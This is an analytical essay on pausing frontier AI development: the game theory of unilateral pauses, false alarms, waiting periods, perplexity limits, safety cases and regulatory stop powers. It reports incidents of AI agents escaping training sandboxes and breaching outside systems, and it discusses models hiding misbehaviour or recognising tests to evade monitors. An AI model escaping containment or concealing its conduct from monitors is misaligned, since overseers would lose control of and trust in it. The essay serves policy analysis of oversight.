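| A pauses | A −1, B −1 | A −6, B +1 |
| A carries on | A +1, B −6 | A −4, B −4 |

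A does better by carrying on, whatever B does. If B pauses, A gains 1 by carrying on but loses 1 by pausing. If B carries on, A loses 4 by carrying on and 6 by pausing. B is in the same position, so both carry on and lose 4 each, although each would have lost only 1 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

More generally, let c be the cost of a pause, g the business that a company loses by pausing alone, and d the cost to each company of the risk that one of them creates. The companies are in this trap whenever

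c/2 < d < c + g.

If d is below c/2, even a joint pause leaves the companies worse off. If d is above c + g, each company will pause without waiting for the other. In the example, d is 2, which is between the two thresholds of 0.5 and 4.

The formula leaves out harm to everyone else. A disaster might harm the public a thousand times as much as it harms the two companies, but this doesn't affect the result unless the companies care about the public or the law makes them pay for the damage.

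Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its 2023 pledge. But OpenAI and Anthropic each paused alone in 2026, which the example seems to rule out.

The main explanation may be that their pauses were short. OpenAI's training pauses lasted 11 days and two weeks, and Anthropic planned six weeks. If the cost of pausing alone is proportional to the length of the pause, the $4 billion for six months becomes about $240 million for 11 days (4 × 11/182). That is well worth paying to remove a $2 billion risk, if 11 days are enough to remove it. With these numbers, a company would pause alone for up to three months. Incidents may also have raised d, because a company that has just broken into someone else's systems can expect much worse treatment from courts and governments if it does so again.

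Pausing alone can also bring benefits that the example leaves out. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that many people joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this, which makes those companies more interested in copying the practice. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice just to fit in, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts recruits. If a reputation for caution attracts staff and customers, g is smaller than it looks.

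It is hard to tell how much the 2026 pauses hurt the developers. Amodei thinks Anthropic lost much of its lead by holding back Mythos, and OpenAI has said its new security standards delayed its research, but neither company appears to have published a figure for lost sales.

The 2026 pauses suggest that a company can pause alone for long enough to repair a known fault. No company has faced a danger that takes a year to fix, which would be a much harder test.

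A government could change the result by fining companies that carry on. In the example, a fine of more than $2 billion would make each company prefer to pause whatever the other did. California's maximum fine of $1 million for breaking a safety framework is about 2,000 times too small. Amodei has proposed a law that would block developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match. Both companies would then have to stop in the same circumstances, though somebody would still have to decide whether a model was above the threshold.

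### Stops that cover too little

A company can pause the wrong activity. The models were in training, testing or other internal work during the breaches at Medicare and Hugging Face, the breaches that Google and Meta reported, and OpenAI's incident of 20 September. Pausing public release would not have prevented any of them.

The version of a model used inside the company can be more dangerous than the one customers get. California alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but "deliberately omits or removes" them during training and experiments. This makes sense in some tests, because if a model refuses every dangerous request, testers can't learn what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. But the model then needs stronger barriers around it during testing than in customer use, and a pause that covers only customers leaves the less protected version running.

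Stopping only the largest training runs has a similar weakness. An agent needs far less computing power to attack a website than a developer needs to train a new model. Suppose a company has one very large run with a 5% chance of a serious escape, and 1,000 smaller jobs with a 0.1% chance each. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − 0.95 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 65%.

Stopping the large run reduces this only to 63%, so a company shouldn't assume that doing so removes most of the danger. Stopping it may still be right if it would produce a much more capable model whose escape would do far more damage. Smaller runs can also help a company find out whether its safeguards work, which is how OpenAI justified continuing them in August.

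OpenAI's September pause was broader, but it applied only to the company's "most capable models". A slightly less capable model might be able to find the same gap. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped, even though its training had "already correctly penalised" the behaviour. If correct penalties did not prevent the escape, other models with similar training may have the same tendency, so retiring one model probably doesn't solve the problem.

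A company can also restart too early. OpenAI used its August training pause to strengthen its security, but 33 days after it announced the pause, a model got out through a gap the company had not yet found. The August repairs may have fixed every weakness OpenAI knew about. During the September pause, OpenAI's simulated attacks found more. According to The Tribune, the weaknesses let agents move between systems and communicate across barriers meant to isolate them.

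The simplest way to avoid gaps in scope is to stop everything, but this also stops the work that would make a restart safe, because safety researchers need to run the dangerous model to find out why it misbehaved. A company could instead stop all work on its strong models by default and approve exceptions one at a time, as OpenAI did with its research jobs in July. It might still approve the wrong job, but it would not leave one running just because nobody had thought to list it among the jobs to stop.

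### What false alarms cost

False alarms cost money. In the earlier worked example, a test flagged 98 harmless models and 18 dangerous ones, or about 5.4 false alarms for each dangerous model. If each alarm leads to a two-week pause, the company loses about 11 weeks of work to false alarms for each dangerous model it catches. With six-week pauses, it loses about 33 weeks. Pausing can still be worthwhile, because the pause rule requires only a 5% chance of danger when the harm is 20 times the cost of a pause, and a flagged model in the example has a 15.5% chance of being dangerous. But about five out of six pauses would be unnecessary, and the people who paid for them would probably be less willing to pause again.

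False alarms also damage a safety team's credibility. Suppose a company's board thinks it equally likely that its safety team raises false alarms for 10% of harmless models or for 40%. As before, 2% of models are dangerous and the team catches 90% of those.

| False alarms so far | Board's estimate that the team's rate is 40% | Chance that the next alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6.8% |
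| One | 80% | 5.1% |
| Two in a row | 94% | 4.6% |

The board pauses for the first two alarms because the chance that they are real is above 5%. Both models turn out to be harmless, so the board ignores the third alarm. This may be a serious mistake, because if the team's true rate is 10% and the team has just been unlucky, the third alarm has a 15.5% chance of being real.

The board often won't know whether an alarm was false, because a pause that worked looks the same afterwards as one that was never needed. A safety team can therefore lose credibility even when it is right. Accusations that the WHO had overreacted to the 2009 influenza pandemic may have contributed to its slow response to Ebola in 2014.

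A team can partly protect itself from blame for false alarms by giving a probability with each alarm, as Japan's earthquake officials do. If it tells the board that an alarm has a 15% chance of being real, the board should expect about 85% of such alarms to be false and can't fairly treat one false alarm as a failure.

It also helps if the company finds something useful during the pause. In September, OpenAI's simulated attacks revealed a serious flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites and programs use. According to The Straits Times, attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, which they have now done. Even someone who thinks OpenAI's models were never close to causing a disaster can see that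 the pause did some good.

### How would Amodei know when to stop?

The triggers described so far concern a particular model or incident. Amodei has also promised that Anthropic would stop altogether if it concluded that AI can't be built safely. He wrote in November that he believes it can be, but "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would find out if he were wrong, or why he would then stop. The promise to stop depends on Anthropic's leaders giving up a belief they built the company on. They might sincerely intend to keep the promise and still never think it was time to stop.

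It's also unclear what evidence could change their minds. The incidents of 2026 all had particular causes, such as a faulty setting or a missing monitor, and the companies set about fixing them. Someone who believes that careful engineering can make AI safe can treat every incident as one more thing to fix. Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment and says Amodei has to believe something like it. The theory may be right, but people could keep believing it through a very long series of failures.

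The best reply is probably that Amodei need not judge alone whether Anthropic's optimism is still justified. He proposes laws that would require companies to publish risk assessments, and government agencies or licensed organisations to test models. He also wants external evaluators to work inside every company. People with no stake in Anthropic could then see the evidence and tell the public if the optimism was no longer justified, even if the company's leaders disagreed. Anthropic has also given up some of its commercial lead for safety, which is modest evidence that its leaders can act against their short-term interests.

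Mowshowitz supports these proposals but doubts that they would force a company to act. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough, and thinks a company could comply with the wording of such a law while hiding what matters. Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's Senate Bill 53 and a separate Responsible Scaling Policy, which he takes as evidence that a company may write one document for the law and another "for real". He also thinks Anthropic has a mixed record of making sacrifices to do the right thing.

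Evaluators with good access could well notice a problem that Anthropic's leaders had missed or explained away. But at present they could only publish a warning, and those same leaders would still decide how to respond.

Amodei could make the promise easier to check by saying now what would change his mind. For example, he could say he would stop if serious breaches continued at the same rate after two rounds of major repairs, or if outside evaluators could no longer tell whether a new model was better behaved or just better at hiding misbehaviour. People would argue about these conditions too, but they could hold him to them more easily than to a future belief.

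Mowshowitz also repeats a request from the writer Scott Alexander, that Amodei say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all the relevant parties. If Amodei says yes, competition is his main reason for continuing, and a verifiable agreement might be enough to make him stop. If he says no, an agreement with competitors would not be enough, and he would need to explain what evidence would persuade him to stop.

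## Rules that stop work without waiting for a warning sign

Most of the 2026 pauses began only after somebody found a problem, such as a breach or a bad test result. Another kind of rule stops work at a fixed time or a measured size, whether or not anyone has seen a sign of danger. Work resumes when the time is up or when somebody shows that it is safe to continue. Ending such a stop is harder than starting it, because the only tests available for showing safety are unvalidated.

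OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced three rules of this kind, and their leaders have proposed two more.

| Rule | What stops | What lets it go on | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's waiting period | A new frontier model's work on its successors | 14 days pass | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed legal waiting period | The same, for a much more capable model | 60 to 90 days pass, unless an agency extends the wait | Congress and the agency |
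| OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit | Development beyond an agreed score | Evidence that people can monitor such models | Nobody has settled this |
| OpenAI's safety cases for training | A frontier reinforcement learning run | A written argument that the run is safe enough | Senior leaders, each with a veto |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | A model's move into internal use or public release | A safety review | OpenAI |

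### Waiting periods

Anthropic's waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build the next generation of AI. If a new model speeds up research, the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up again, so people have less and less time to examine each one. Amodei thinks today's AI cannot yet build its successor without human involvement, but may be able to soon. He calls doing so "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company".

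Anthropic's rule bars a newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a blog post that also collects criticism of Amodei's plans. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that a qualified agency could extend this wait and safety work would be exempt. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as experiments, so the company has not promised to keep the 14-day wait.

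Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei's comparison of the legal wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. The pace of AI development could get out of hand quickly if each model speeds up work on the next. For example, if a company needs 180 days to build its next model, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, the following models take 120 days, 80 days, 53 days and so on. The company finishes its ninth model on day 526. On paper it would have built infinitely many by day 540, which is impossible in practice because experiments and chips take time.

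Now suppose each new model has to wait before it can help, and work on the next one stands still in the meantime:

| Wait | Models finished by day 540 |
|---|---|
| None | No limit on paper |
| 14 days | 5 |
| 60 days | 3 |
| 90 days | 2 |

The wait slows development most when research is fastest. A 60-day wait lengthens a 120-day cycle by half, but makes a 16-day cycle almost five times as long. The rule doesn't require anyone to measure how much AI is speeding up research, which Anthropic has found difficult for its own threshold. The example overstates the delay, though, because the company's staff and older models would keep working on the next model during the wait.

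A wait also helps only if people use it to examine the new model. Anthropic's wait ends automatically, as a Japanese earthquake advisory does, without anyone having to show that the model is safe. Fourteen days is short for a serious examination. OpenAI has given Transluce six weeks and Apollo Research four months for their first assessments. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be long enough for Transluce's assessment but not for Apollo's. The proposed agency could allow more time, but its officials would need a reason, which the developer could dispute as it can dispute a test result.

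A company could avoid the wait by describing a strong model as a minor update that does not advance the frontier. It could also start the waiting period with an early version of the model and keep training it in the meantime. The exemption for safety work is easy to stretch too, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably probably also makes it better at research. Removing the exemption would be worse, since safety staff may need to use the new model to find out what is wrong with it. Outsiders could instead check records of which jobs the model worked on during the wait.

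### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI's proposal would stop development when a model reaches a certain level of capability, measured by how well it predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. Developers would agree not to go beyond a first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a "concrete milestone". Eight days later, Altman and Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the proposal for shared capability thresholds described earlier.

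Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by a text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.04)/4, or about 0.80, and the perplexity is about 2.2. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

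Pachocki published some of OpenAI's own log-perplexities. The two middle columns below follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
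| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki expects "transformative capabilities" in the last range, but he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. This is probably the best argument for his limit. A developer can't set a threshold for a danger that nobody has thought of, but it can agree to stop at a certain number and look for new dangers. The number would still be somewhat arbitrary. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that perplexity fell as mathematical ability rose, but doubts that this shows one caused the other, since everything about the models was improving at the same time.

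Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the measure himself:

- Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after pretraining. Reasoning in steps makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that floor, small drops in perplexity will mean larger gains in intelligence.

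The floor affects how far apart successive limits should be. Improving from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of a model's avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only a fifth if the floor is 0.3.

The most serious problem with using perplexity to trigger a pause seems to be that it misses some kinds of progress. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. During that time OpenAI went from chatbots to agents such as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of this progress. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit might apply to more of the next few years' progress, but a developer that had reached it could still put its effort into the training that follows pretraining.

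Scores are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity (average loss per token) of 0.80, for a total loss of 200. Another company's model uses longer tokens and splits the same passage into 200 tokens. If it predicts the passage equally well, its total loss is also 200, but its log-perplexity is 1.00. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models that OpenAI credits with transformative abilities. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead, which would give both models the same score.

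InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures because OpenAI measured them on its own internal code. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same text, using the same tokens, and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that two companies can compare scores if they cooperate, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's own numbers. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but says it's possible, because OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

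Anthropic has not published its scores. Mowshowitz thinks US securities law may make publishing them difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after the company's stock-market listing ends.

Publishing the test would let everyone run it, but developers could then train on it and the scores would mean little. An independent body could keep the test secret and run it for all developers, but it would need access to every company's unreleased models.

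A limit would also give companies close to it a reason to make their perplexity look high, whereas a low score is now something to boast about. They could propose a test text that is hard to predict, or use longer tokens.

Pachocki did not specify the plan's milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). His one example was a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. He also set no first limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Even with a limit in place, somebody would have to judge whether people can still monitor a model that may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR raised this difficulty about GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody has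 a validated test for it.

### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases on 28 September, while its training pause was still in force. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under this rule, a run would stop if nobody wrote the safety case or nobody accepted it.

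The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the evidence and precautions OpenAI has in mind:

- People and AI agents have checked the training data, and the system that grades the model penalises it for exploiting flaws in its tasks.
- Automated graders can't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to disguise it.
- The developer tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and has set levels that would block the run.
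- Teams have used versions of the model from the run itself to attack the barriers around it, and have closed the gaps they found.
- Live monitoring catches as many harmful actions as possible, alerts someone on call and can pause the run.
- Nobody can alter the records of what the agents did.

Several senior leaders would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists the reviewers as the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. This veto rule is stricter than the *Preparedness Framework*, which lets OpenAI's leadership reject its safety advisers' recommendations. If three reviewers were as accurate as the experts in the earlier committee example and judged independently, they would stop 97% of dangerous runs and 27% of harmless ones. But they would all read the same safety case, so their mistakes would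 probably not be independent.

The leaders responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously. It may also give them a reason to play down an incident, so someone outside their team should decide how serious it was.

One of the guidelines requires a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. It would not have helped on 20 September, because a reviewer acknowledged that day's alert and the run continued. The 30-minute rule from August is stricter, because acknowledging an alert is not enough to keep a run going.

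The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. In November OpenAI described a wider system with three stages: research, internal use and public release. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. During research OpenAI can't yet be confident that the model will behave well, so it relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the model can reach. During internal use, employees can give the model access to the wider internet, Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on controls that stop it from leaking data or getting around restrictions.

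OpenAI says its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. This wording doesn't require a review to involve the group. The account also doesn't give a score or failure rate that would keep a model at its current stage, so reviewers have to decide what is good enough.

### What a safety case can prove

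Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have long records of failures to draw on. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls the debate about using them for frontier AI "nascent". OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

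Anthropic's 2024 safety case sketches suggest that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a model. Establishing such a limit takes a lot of evidence. If a team tries n times to get a model to escape and it never does, the team can be about 95% confident that the chance of escape per attempt is below 3/n. To show that the chance is below one in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 attempts without an escape. The team must repeat the attempts for each new model, and they must resemble the real run, which is doubtful if the model can tell that it is being tested.

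A developer might instead argue that several layers of protection would all have to fail. If four layers each fail 10% of the time and fail independently, all four fail together once in 10,000 times (0.1⁴). But if in 1% of cases the model finds a single trick that gets past all four, the chance of a complete failure is about 1%, or 100 times as high. The result depends almost entirely on that 1% figure, which nobody has the data to estimate.

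Even a precise estimate of the risk would not settle whether it is low enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, but METR found no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

A safety case therefore needs the same missing measurements as a capability threshold. But like the 30-minute rule, it reverses the burden of proof, so a lack of evidence stops the run if the reviewers are strict. The developer must also write down its assumptions, so people can see when one fails, as OpenAI's assumption about internet access did in September.

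The main danger is that safety cases become routine. The people who write them want the run to go ahead and can choose which claims to argue for. After ten approvals, they may copy the eleventh case from the tenth, even though the new model is much more capable. Outside reviewers could look for claims the company left out, but OpenAI's guidelines, as IT之家 describes them, give the vetoes to its own leaders.

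### Agreements to stop together

Waiting periods and safety cases are less costly for a company if its competitors follow them too. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme they called coordinated pausing:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails an agreed set of tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
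3. The other developers hear about the failure and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and work resumes once adequate safety measures are in place.

The scheme does need one warning sign to start, the failed test. But the other companies then stop by default, even if nobody has found anything wrong with their models. This makes sense if similar companies' models tend to develop the same dangerous abilities within a few months of each other.

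A shared trigger also makes every company pause when any one company has a false alarm. Suppose five companies each test one harmless model, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. There is a 41% chance that at least one model fails and all five companies pause, compared with a 10% chance for each company acting on its own. A shared trigger therefore needs more accurate tests than a private one, or a shorter pause.

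This could let companies escape the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Anthropic made a related argument in June 2026, when it called for developers to have the option of pausing together. But each company would need to know that the other had stopped, because one that secretly carried on would take business from the other. An outsider might be able to see that a data centre is using a lot of electricity, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or serving customers. OpenAI complains that it already makes safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

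Antitrust law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint pause could look like an agreement to hold back new products. Lawyers already advise labs on this risk, as in Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026). Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of their scheme, which carry different levels of legal risk. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and let it coordinate the pause, or follow a law that requires them all to stop. A law would largely avoid the antitrust problem because the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

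Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body by early 2027, with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could write common tests and restart conditions, which would reduce uncertainty about what competitors are doing. But if the companies control it, they will also decide how strict the tests are.

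### Powers to stop a model from outside

In June 2026 the US government revoked public access to Fable 5, then Anthropic's latest model, because of security fears. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House AI adviser, argues that the government had in effect created a licensing system without deciding what a company must do to get a licence. The author expected officials to refuse every request for a general release until they had a standard. The stop did not last, and by November Anthropic was releasing updated versions of Fable. The episode still shows that a government can stop a model quickly on weak evidence, and that a developer needs to know the conditions for restarting if it is to do anything useful in the meantime.

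The other outside powers, existing and proposed, would each rest on a different finding:

| Power | Finding needed | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, since August 2026 | The Commission considers a restriction necessary and appropriate | A model's availability on the EU market |
| Review before release, proposed by Demis Hassabis | The model has not passed | Release in the United States, once the review is compulsory |
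| Mandatory testing, proposed by Amodei | A regulator finds an unacceptable risk | Release, training or internal use |
| Capability thresholds, proposed by Amodei | A model is above a threshold without matching safety improvements | Training or deployment |

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to a suspected risk. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. That standard is broad, so the Commission doesn't have to wait for a particular test score. But a developer can challenge a broad judgement in court, and because the power covers models on the market, it would do little about an agent that escapes during training in California.

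In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Testing would be voluntary at first. AI companies would fund the body, but most of its board would be independent, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Because the review would come just before release, it would miss dangers that arise during training and internal use.

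Amodei's principles for legislation would let regulators block the training and internal use of frontier models as well as their release. He wants developers to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power and wants a qualified agency to set them, but Diario TI notes that he proposes no values. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which prefers capability tests to perplexity but has not named a concrete alternative.

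Amodei suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, could set the thresholds, but in June it did not look ready to. Hyperdimensional reported that senior officials had fired CAISI's new head within days of hiring him, and that the remaining staff had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the crisis over Anthropic's Mythos model. An agency in that condition could not run good tests and might approve everything or block everything.

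Some critics worry about giving a regulator such power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that leading companies would end up writing the rules and keeping others out. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which should spare small companies the cost, but a small company might become subject to the rules just as it was about to catch up.

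Others think the plan is too weak. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently. A permanent ban needs no restart condition, but someone would still have to decide when a model had become superintelligent.

None of these American proposals is likely to become law soon. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even with all their votes, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.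 Wiblin sees a better chance for narrower measures that both parties already support, such as making companies protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models.
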